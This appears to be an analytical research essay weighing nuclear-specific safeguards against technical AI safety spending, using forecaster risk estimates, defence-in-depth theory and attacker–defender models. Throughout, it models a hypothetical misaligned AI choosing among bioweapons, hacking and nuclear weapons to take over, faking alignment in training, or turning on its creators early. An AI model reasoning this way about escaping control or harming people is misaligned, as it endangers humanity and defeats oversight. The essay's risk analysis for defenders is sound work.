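Going by their median forecasts, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction about 2% of the time, and the experts thought about 7%, though the experts' figure is based on only 13 people. The two groups disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe, which the institute thinks may reflect their views on nuclear winter more than on the chance of war. Other estimates fall in a similar range. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war at 0.1% by 2120, and Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100.

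By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate of the chance that misaligned AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 to more than 10%. The figure in Denkenberger and colleagues' model is lower, at about 5%, though it covers the next hundred years. Both are far higher than the estimates of extinction through nuclear war, but both are more than four years old, and the estimates come from different people. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons. Superforecasters also tended to give lower risks than experts in general, so their nuclear estimates may not be comparable with Carlsmith's AI estimate.

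### The ranking depends on what counts

The next table uses these numbers to roughly compare spending $500 million on fail-safe reviews with spending it on technical AI safety. It shows the reduction in risk, in percentage points, if AI causes 20% of the nuclear risk, misaligned AI causes 40% of that part, and the money reduces misalignment by 1.6%. The last row uses the 7% and 2% chances that a nuclear catastrophe leads to extinction, and an AI risk of 5.4%.

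| What counts | Reviews, experts' numbers | AI safety, experts' numbers | Reviews, superforecasters' numbers | AI safety, superforecasters' numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven nuclear catastrophe | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| Nuclear catastrophe from any cause | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Permanent loss of humanity's future | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00006 | 0.09 |

If only AI-driven nuclear catastrophe counts, the reviews reduce about five times as much risk per dollar as AI safety work on the experts' estimates, but about half as much on the superforecasters'. This comparison depends on how well the reviews would work and how much the money would help to get them adopted. It doesn't depend on how likely such a catastrophe is, because both options reduce the same risk and its size cancels out. On the experts' estimates, the reviews would reduce more risk per dollar even if misaligned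 AI caused all of the AI-driven risk.

Counting the risk of ordinary nuclear war makes reviews five times as valuable but doesn't change the value of AI safety work, so reviews are worth more per dollar under both sets of numbers. A hotline or a longer delay before launch would gain a similar amount of value, because a leader can use either in a crisis that has nothing to do with AI. A ban on AI in launch decisions would gain little or none.

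A measure that reduces the risk of an AI-driven nuclear war can also make other nuclear wars more likely. Suppose that cutting a state's forces would reduce the AI-driven fifth of the risk by 20%, which is 4% of the total risk. If the cuts also made other nuclear wars 5% more likely, for example by making a first strike more tempting, they would add back the same 4%. Even changes in procedure could have this effect. In the 2024 survey, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, partly because it might weaken deterrence.

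If only the permanent loss of humanity's future counts, AI safety work buys about eight times as much risk reduction per dollar as changes to nuclear forces on the experts' estimates, and more than a thousand times as much on the superforecasters'. The second ratio is exaggerated, since superforecasters would probably put the AI risk below 5.4%, but AI safety would still come out ahead if they put it at a hundredth of that.

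The experts' ratio is much less secure. If AI safety spending grows to six times the level in the model, its benefit falls from 0.09 to about 0.015 percentage points, only slightly more than the 0.01 for reviews. A nuclear war might also ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. The researchers in ALLFED's survey estimated on average that a full-scale war would destroy 42% of humanity's potential. With that figure in place of 7%, reviews would be worth about 0.06 percentage points, which is less than the 0.09 for AI safety at the model's level of spending but about four times the 0.015 at the higher level.

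Changes to forces are missing from the table because only small groups answered the 2024 survey's questions about them, and its 23 policies did not include retiring the American silo missiles or taking them off alert. The cost of such changes depends on who pays. Retiring the silo missiles would save a government money, and turning the safety switches that take them off alert would cost it very little. A foundation would pay only for the research and persuasion to bring about the decision.

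An example with invented numbers can still show how persuasive such a campaign would have to be. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on persuading a president to take the silo missiles off alert, and that taking them off alert would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 10%, whatever the cause. On the experts' numbers, if the campaign raised the chance of that decision by more than about one in 800, it would do more than AI safety work to prevent an AI-driven nuclear catastrophe. To do more than AI safety work for humanity's long-term future, at the old level of spending, it would have to raise the chance by about one in 20.

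## When does defence in depth justify nuclear-specific work?

Estimates of each option's benefits per dollar leave out how the options affect one another. A nuclear safeguard matters against a misaligned AI only if safety research has failed, and it does little good if the AI can reach the same goal by other means. Aird's case for including some nuclear work in a defence in depth therefore depends on whether the safeguard would still hold after other defences failed, and on how easily the AI could get around it.

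### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort protections into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover from it. A danger has to get through all three layers, so the chance that it causes extinction is:

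p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

One of their examples is a false alarm that starts a nuclear war, followed by a nuclear winter. Better checks on warnings would help prevent the war, and emergency food would add resilience. Response is harder, because a few people can turn a small error into enormous damage in a single step. That leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one such step could prevent most of the harm.

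Halving any of the three chances halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how easily people could halve each one, rather than how many percentage points they could remove. A chance close to 100% is often the hardest to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, almost nothing can keep the damage local, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids and secure food supplies. Similarly, almost nothing can keep the damage of a nuclear war local once hundreds of missiles are flying towards cities.

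The argument for funding all three layers rests on diminishing returns. As a funder keeps improving one layer, the cheap improvements run out, and eventually the next dollar does more good in another layer. A funder with little money may never reach that point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that defence in depth tends to be best "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total". This is close to Aird's condition that resources should grow first.

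The paper gives less support to Aird's conclusion. It does not cover how to divide money between different dangers, and it leaves out interactions between layers. Technical AI safety and most nuclear safeguards also belong mainly to the prevention layer, so the three-layer argument does not show that both are needed. It better supports adding emergency food to either of them. The chances of failure of two safeguards in one layer can still be multiplied together, but only if an AI has to defeat both and they fail for different reasons.

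### Safeguards that fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much defence in depth depends on whether safety techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they all fail in exactly the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no better than using one.

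Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques take few extra resources to add to today's models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the better ones; in the second, an AI does the rating; and in the third, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Five of the seven conditions could make all three techniques fail, including a model learning early in training to pretend to be aligned and a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaved well in training but carried the wrong lesson into new situations.

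Dung and Mai base the comparison on reasoning, not experiments, and call it exploratory. Their advice is still useful: a technique that fails for different reasons from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails whenever the others do.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for nuclear-specific work. If a missile cannot launch until a technician visits its silo, that safeguard still works when a model has learned the wrong lesson in training. But Dung and Mai did not examine nuclear safeguards, and some of these could fail for the same reasons as AI safety work. The most obvious shared cause is an AI capable enough to fool its developers and break into a launch network.

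Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI safety work and nuclear safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time, and halving the nuclear failures lowers this to 0.5%. Now suppose that half of each one's failures come from a shared cause that makes both fail together. Both then fail about 5.3% of the time, and halving the remaining nuclear failures lowers this only to about 5.1%.

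A shared cause of failure therefore both increases the danger and makes ordinary nuclear safeguards less useful. Evidence that alignment techniques tend to fail together is a reason to want another kind of protection, but not every nuclear project provides it. Software that checks launch orders could have the same flaws as other software, and an AI that watches a military network for intruders could itself be misaligned. Physical measures, such as installing switches at the silos and keeping warheads in storage, are more independent.

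Political tension can also weaken several safeguards at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes there that they could no longer taxi on separate routes. A confrontation between the United States and China could similarly push both countries to test AI less carefully, put more missiles on alert and doubt what the other said over a hotline. Unlike new equipment at missile silos, reducing such tension would strengthen both AI safety and nuclear safeguards.

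### Do attackers switch to other targets?

The other threat to layered defence is substitution, in which an attacker blocked from using one tool switches to another. Some of the best evidence comes from airport security. In the early 1970s, American airports installed metal detectors and screened passengers more thoroughly in response to a wave of hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review that combined five studies of such measures. Hijackings fell by about six per period studied, but other attacks, such as bombings and assassinations, rose by about 6.8. The total number of attacks did not change significantly.

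*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found the same pattern in data from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings and assassinations. Embassies with stronger security suffered fewer sieges, but assassinations rose. But some kinds of attack rose and fell together, so a policy against one could also reduce another.

Later work suggests that switching is far from automatic. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. They found that some other kinds of attack became more common afterwards, while others became less common even though nobody had done anything new to prevent them.

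AI might switch methods more readily than terrorists do. A terrorist group may know how to hijack a plane but not how to build a bomb, whereas one AI could be good at both hacking and biology. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar problem in training, where an AI penalised for one bad behaviour may move to the most similar behaviour that escapes the penalty. But an AI also needs access to equipment and people, and it might have that access for only one method.

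### Powell's four cases

In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2007) worked out how a government should protect several sites against an enemy who chooses where to strike. Each of the four cases he considered resembles part of the choice between AI safety and nuclear work.

In the simplest case, protecting one site does nothing for the others. A follow-up paper, *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, shows that a defender who must act before the attacker chooses does best by making the attacker's best option as poor as possible. The defender works on the most attractive target until another becomes equally attractive, then works on both. If engineered diseases are an AI's best tool, the defender would start with those and turn to nuclear safeguards once a nuclear attack became equally attractive.

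Powell's second case adds spending that protects every site at once, such as intelligence or border defence. Technical AI safety is the equivalent here. The third case is a threat that is only partly deliberate. Powell's example is disease, which can come from terrorists or from nature, and nuclear war can likewise result from a scheming AI or a faulty sensor. In the fourth case, the defender does not know which target the attacker prefers, just as nobody knows which target a future AI would prefer.

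Bier (2005) describes a related model in *Choosing What to Protect* and notes that it could be used to compare defences against nuclear and biological attacks on the same city. In that model, strengthening one target makes an attack on another more likely, so a defender can make a target "too secure" by diverting attacks to something more valuable. Nuclear safeguards could have this effect if they pushed an AI from nuclear threats to engineered diseases, since RAND considered a combination of diseases a more plausible cause of extinction. This could happen only if the AI would otherwise have preferred nuclear weapons.

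### An illustration with three tools

Suppose a hostile AI would have a 50% chance of taking over if it used bioweapons, 40% if it used hacking and 20% if it used nuclear weapons (these numbers are invented). If it tries only the method most likely to work, it will choose bioweapons, so halving the nuclear figure would not reduce its overall chance of taking over.

If the AI can try all three, and the attempts are independent, it fails only if every attempt fails:

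P(success) = 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.2) = 0.76

Halving the nuclear chance to 0.1 lowers this to 0.73. The change is small because the nuclear tool matters only when both other tools have failed, which happens 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time.

The table compares this with other ways to spend the same effort. In the last row, the chance that the hostile AI exists falls from 1 to 0.5.

| Change | AI uses only its best tool | AI tries all three |
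|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Halve the nuclear chance | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Halve the hacking chance | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Halve the bioweapons chance | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Halve the chance that a hostile AI exists | 0.25 | 0.38 |

If an AI uses only its best tool, halving the bioweapons chance cuts the risk by less than half, because the AI switches to hacking. Only work on the AI itself halves the risk in both columns.

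Real behaviour would probably fall between the two columns. A failed attempt might alert people, who could then shut the AI down before it tried anything else, so the AI would have a reason to start with its best tool. But planning for only one attack is risky. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* finds that a defender who expects a single attack suffers greater losses when the attacker can strike several targets.

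The result changes if a plan needs two tools together. For example, an AI might have to hack into a launch network before it could use the weapons to coerce a government. If the hacking works 40% of the time and the coercion then works 20% of the time, the plan succeeds 8% of the time. Halving either chance lowers this to 4%, and blocking either step stops the plan. Cyber defence and nuclear safeguards are then two ways to stop the same attack, and a funder could choose the cheaper. However, an AI that could succeed half the time with bioweapons would have little reason to choose a plan that works 8% of the time.

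All these figures are chances of a takeover. Someone who cares only about nuclear catastrophe would judge the safeguards differently. If the AI tries all three tools, and success with nuclear weapons means detonating many of them, the safeguards cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from 20% to 10% while barely changing the chance of a takeover.

### When is nuclear work worth adding?

Nuclear safeguards become more valuable as the other tools get harder to use. Suppose defenders cut the chances of success with bioweapons and hacking to 0.1 each. Nuclear weapons, at 0.2, are then the AI's best tool, and halving that chance halves the success of an AI that uses only its best tool. For an AI that tries all three, halving it lowers the chance of success from about 35% to 27%, a reduction of almost a quarter, compared with 4% before the other defences improved.

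Hardening the last tool could also deter an attack altogether. Bier also considers an attacker that loses something by attacking, such as the benefits of good relations with the defender. An AI that would give up a useful and fairly free existence by attacking might not try unless it had, say, a 15% chance of success. Lowering its chance of success with bioweapons and hacking to 10% would not deter it while nuclear weapons still offered 20%. But the world is far from this situation, since OpenAI's models recently broke through a network that AISI had hardened.

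The illustration leaves out an advantage of nuclear work, the small number of nuclear states. Bier found that when targets of roughly equal value become very numerous, protecting them individually is no longer worthwhile. Schneier (2008), a security expert, recommended a paper that similarly argues that protection makes sense only when people can protect a whole class of targets and losing one would be extremely serious. Nobody can secure every computer an AI might hack, but only nine states have nuclear weapons. Protecting the whole class would still mean protecting the forces of all nine, because if only the United States added steps at its silos, an AI could look for a way into Russia's forces instead.

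Diminishing returns in AI safety would also strengthen the case for nuclear-specific work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that halving the chance of a hostile AI costs $1 billion the first time, and that each further halving costs twice as much as the last. Suppose also that halving the chance that such an AI could use nuclear weapons costs $3 billion. Someone who wants to prevent only the nuclear catastrophe should pay for two halvings on the AI side, at $1 billion and $2 billion, and then for the nuclear safeguards, because a third halving on the AI side would cost $4 billion.

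Someone who wants to prevent any AI takeover should wait much longer before funding nuclear safeguards. If the AI tries all three tools as in the first illustration, halving the nuclear chance lowers the total risk by only 4%. That is worse value than the sixth halving on the AI side, which costs $32 billion, but better than the seventh, which costs $64 billion. This person would therefore spend the first $63 billion on AI safety. The same diminishing returns on AI safety work can justify nuclear work for one purpose but not for another.

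It is unclear how far returns on AI safety funding have diminished. Funding has grown enormously, but some of the problems that the incidents of 2026 exposed might be fairly cheap to fix. If funders are running short of good projects, the field may lack capable people to start them rather than useful work to do.

Another reason for nuclear work is that an early AI might have few other options, because it might not yet be able to make a disease or hide on stolen computers. Sotala argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that an AI could become dangerous well before it became superintelligent. In a post about that work, Sotala (2018) suggests that an AI might turn on its creators without aiming to take over the world, perhaps to gain some independence before a more powerful AI appeared. If it acted too early, its plan could fail and still kill hundreds of millions of people.

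Suppose such an AI had a 2% chance of success with bioweapons, 5% with hacking and 10% with nuclear weapons. If it used only its best option, halving the nuclear chance would halve its overall chance of success, even with no work on the other two. Nuclear weapons could be its best option because the warheads already exist.

However, a weak AI is also the easiest kind to control directly. Hausken and Zhuang (2011) modelled a government that can attack a terrorist group's resources or defend against the group. When the group has few resources, the government does best by attacking those resources enough to deter the group and spending nothing on defence. For an early AI, the equivalent is limiting its computing capacity and permissions, or shutting it down. Nuclear safeguards would add most if an early AI's developers failed to notice what it was doing, or were too careless to monitor it.

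### Dangers that do not look for another way

When engineers fix a faulty sensor that could start a war, the risk does not shift elsewhere in response. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) shows why this matters when a government divides money between defending against deliberate attacks and natural disasters. Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can respond to the protection of one city by attacking an unprotected one. As the number of possible targets grows, strengthening individual sites against terrorists becomes less worthwhile, and protection against natural disasters becomes relatively more attractive.

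Zhuang and Bier say their result does not count against measures that protect everything at once, such as intelligence. The result therefore supports technical AI safety as the main defence against a scheming AI, and nuclear safeguards as a defence against accidents. If, as in the earlier rough comparison, AI causes 20% of the risk of nuclear catastrophe and misaligned AI causes 40% of that share, only 8% of the risk comes from an AI that might switch tools. A second check on missile warnings would keep most of its value even if every misaligned AI found a way around it.

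Some of the remaining risk comes from people, who can also adapt. Leaders may take more risks if they feel safer, and a government that cannot find its rival's submarines may look for its missile trucks instead. Zhuang and Bier found that stronger defences can make an attacker either give up or try harder. The argument for defence in depth works best for false alarms, equipment faults and unauthorised launches by mistake. The benefit in these cases is large enough to justify some nuclear work today, regardless of the risk of AI takeover.

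Another good reason for nuclear-specific work is that some people and money cannot move to AI safety. An engineer who has spent twenty years on missile warning systems may be of little use in an alignment laboratory, and Congress will not transfer the Pentagon's budget for command and control to one. By working on better warning checks, such an engineer gives up other nuclear work rather than AI safety work. The same is true of a foundation whose rules limit it to nuclear policy. But some skills transfer. A computer security expert could protect either a launch network or the files of an advanced AI model, so the value of AI safety work still matters in deciding what that person should do.

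Not all these conditions have to hold. Protection against ordinary accidents can justify a nuclear project by itself, and so can having money with no better use. But a project defended as a backup to AI safety has to be able to work when AI safety fails. If the same AI could defeat both, the backup argument fails, even if other tools have been hardened, returns are diminishing or the AI is an early one.

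### Does nuclear work have to wait for more resources?

Aird thought nuclear work might become worthwhile once resources had grown and people had taken the easier gains. The models of attackers and defenders partly support this view. In Bier's model, a defender with a larger budget is more likely to protect both targets. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* similarly finds that a defender with little money should put a larger share of it into the most valuable target.

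But a growing budget does not by itself justify nuclear-specific work. If an AI had a hundred equally good tools for doing harm, a funder could spend a great deal on nuclear safeguards and still leave it ninety-nine others. More money might then do more good in AI safety, even at diminishing returns, because that work applies to every tool. The choice depends on how much the next dollar would achieve in each field, which varies with the AI's alternatives as well as the budget.

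Some of the easier gains are themselves nuclear, such as taking the silo missiles off alert, and advocates could argue for them without waiting for a large AI safety budget. Aird's condition makes more sense for expensive projects, such as replacing equipment across a whole command network, unless a government is already paying for the replacement.

Changes to nuclear equipment can take a decade or more, so waiting to start them could also mean missing the period when an early AI has few alternatives to nuclear weapons. Measures that governments can adopt within months would avoid this problem.

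Aird's condition is therefore a reasonable rule for a funder who can fund either field, cares mainly about AI takeover and is considering a costly nuclear project. It is a poor rule for cheap measures, for people who already work on nuclear weapons, and for anyone who also wants to prevent nuclear war not caused by AI.

### Can a portfolio excuse weak projects?

Calling something part of a portfolio can make it sound worthwhile even when a direct comparison would favour an alternative. American spending on protection against terrorism after 2001 shows how this can happen. Bier describes a formula that guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of certain federal grants, and says that Wyoming received more per person than New York. An official in a rural county in Washington state complained of "getting stuff we won't use" when Seattle needed it more. A separate programme for the cities at highest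 risk grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year.

Each of those grants could have been presented as part of a layered national defence. Political bargaining explains much of the waste, but a vague idea of balance made the waste easier to defend. Nuclear projects could benefit from the same vagueness, because few people would object to spending a small share of a large AI budget on nuclear-specific work.

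Funders don't know which tool an AI would use, so there is a case for hedging. Bier points out that nobody would want the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack would be, because terrorists might have no access to the virus. But uncertainty supports spending on nuclear safeguards only to the extent that nuclear weapons might turn out to be the AI's best option. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI's best tool is a bioweapon that works half the time, and a 10% chance that it is a nuclear weapon that works a fifth of the time. Halving the nuclear weapon's chance of working then lowers the average risk of a takeover from 47% to 46%. This helps, but the same effort might achieve more elsewhere.

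A small funder also doesn't need to build a balanced portfolio alone. If governments and other foundations already pay for several layers of defence, a foundation with $5 million can put it all into whichever project would do the most good, because its spending is too small to exhaust the best opportunities in the field. Sometimes that will be a nuclear project, such as a study of how quickly crews could return silo missiles to alert, which might help a president decide to take them off alert. Another general conference on AI and nuclear weapons could fit equally well into a balanced portfolio without making any launch harder.
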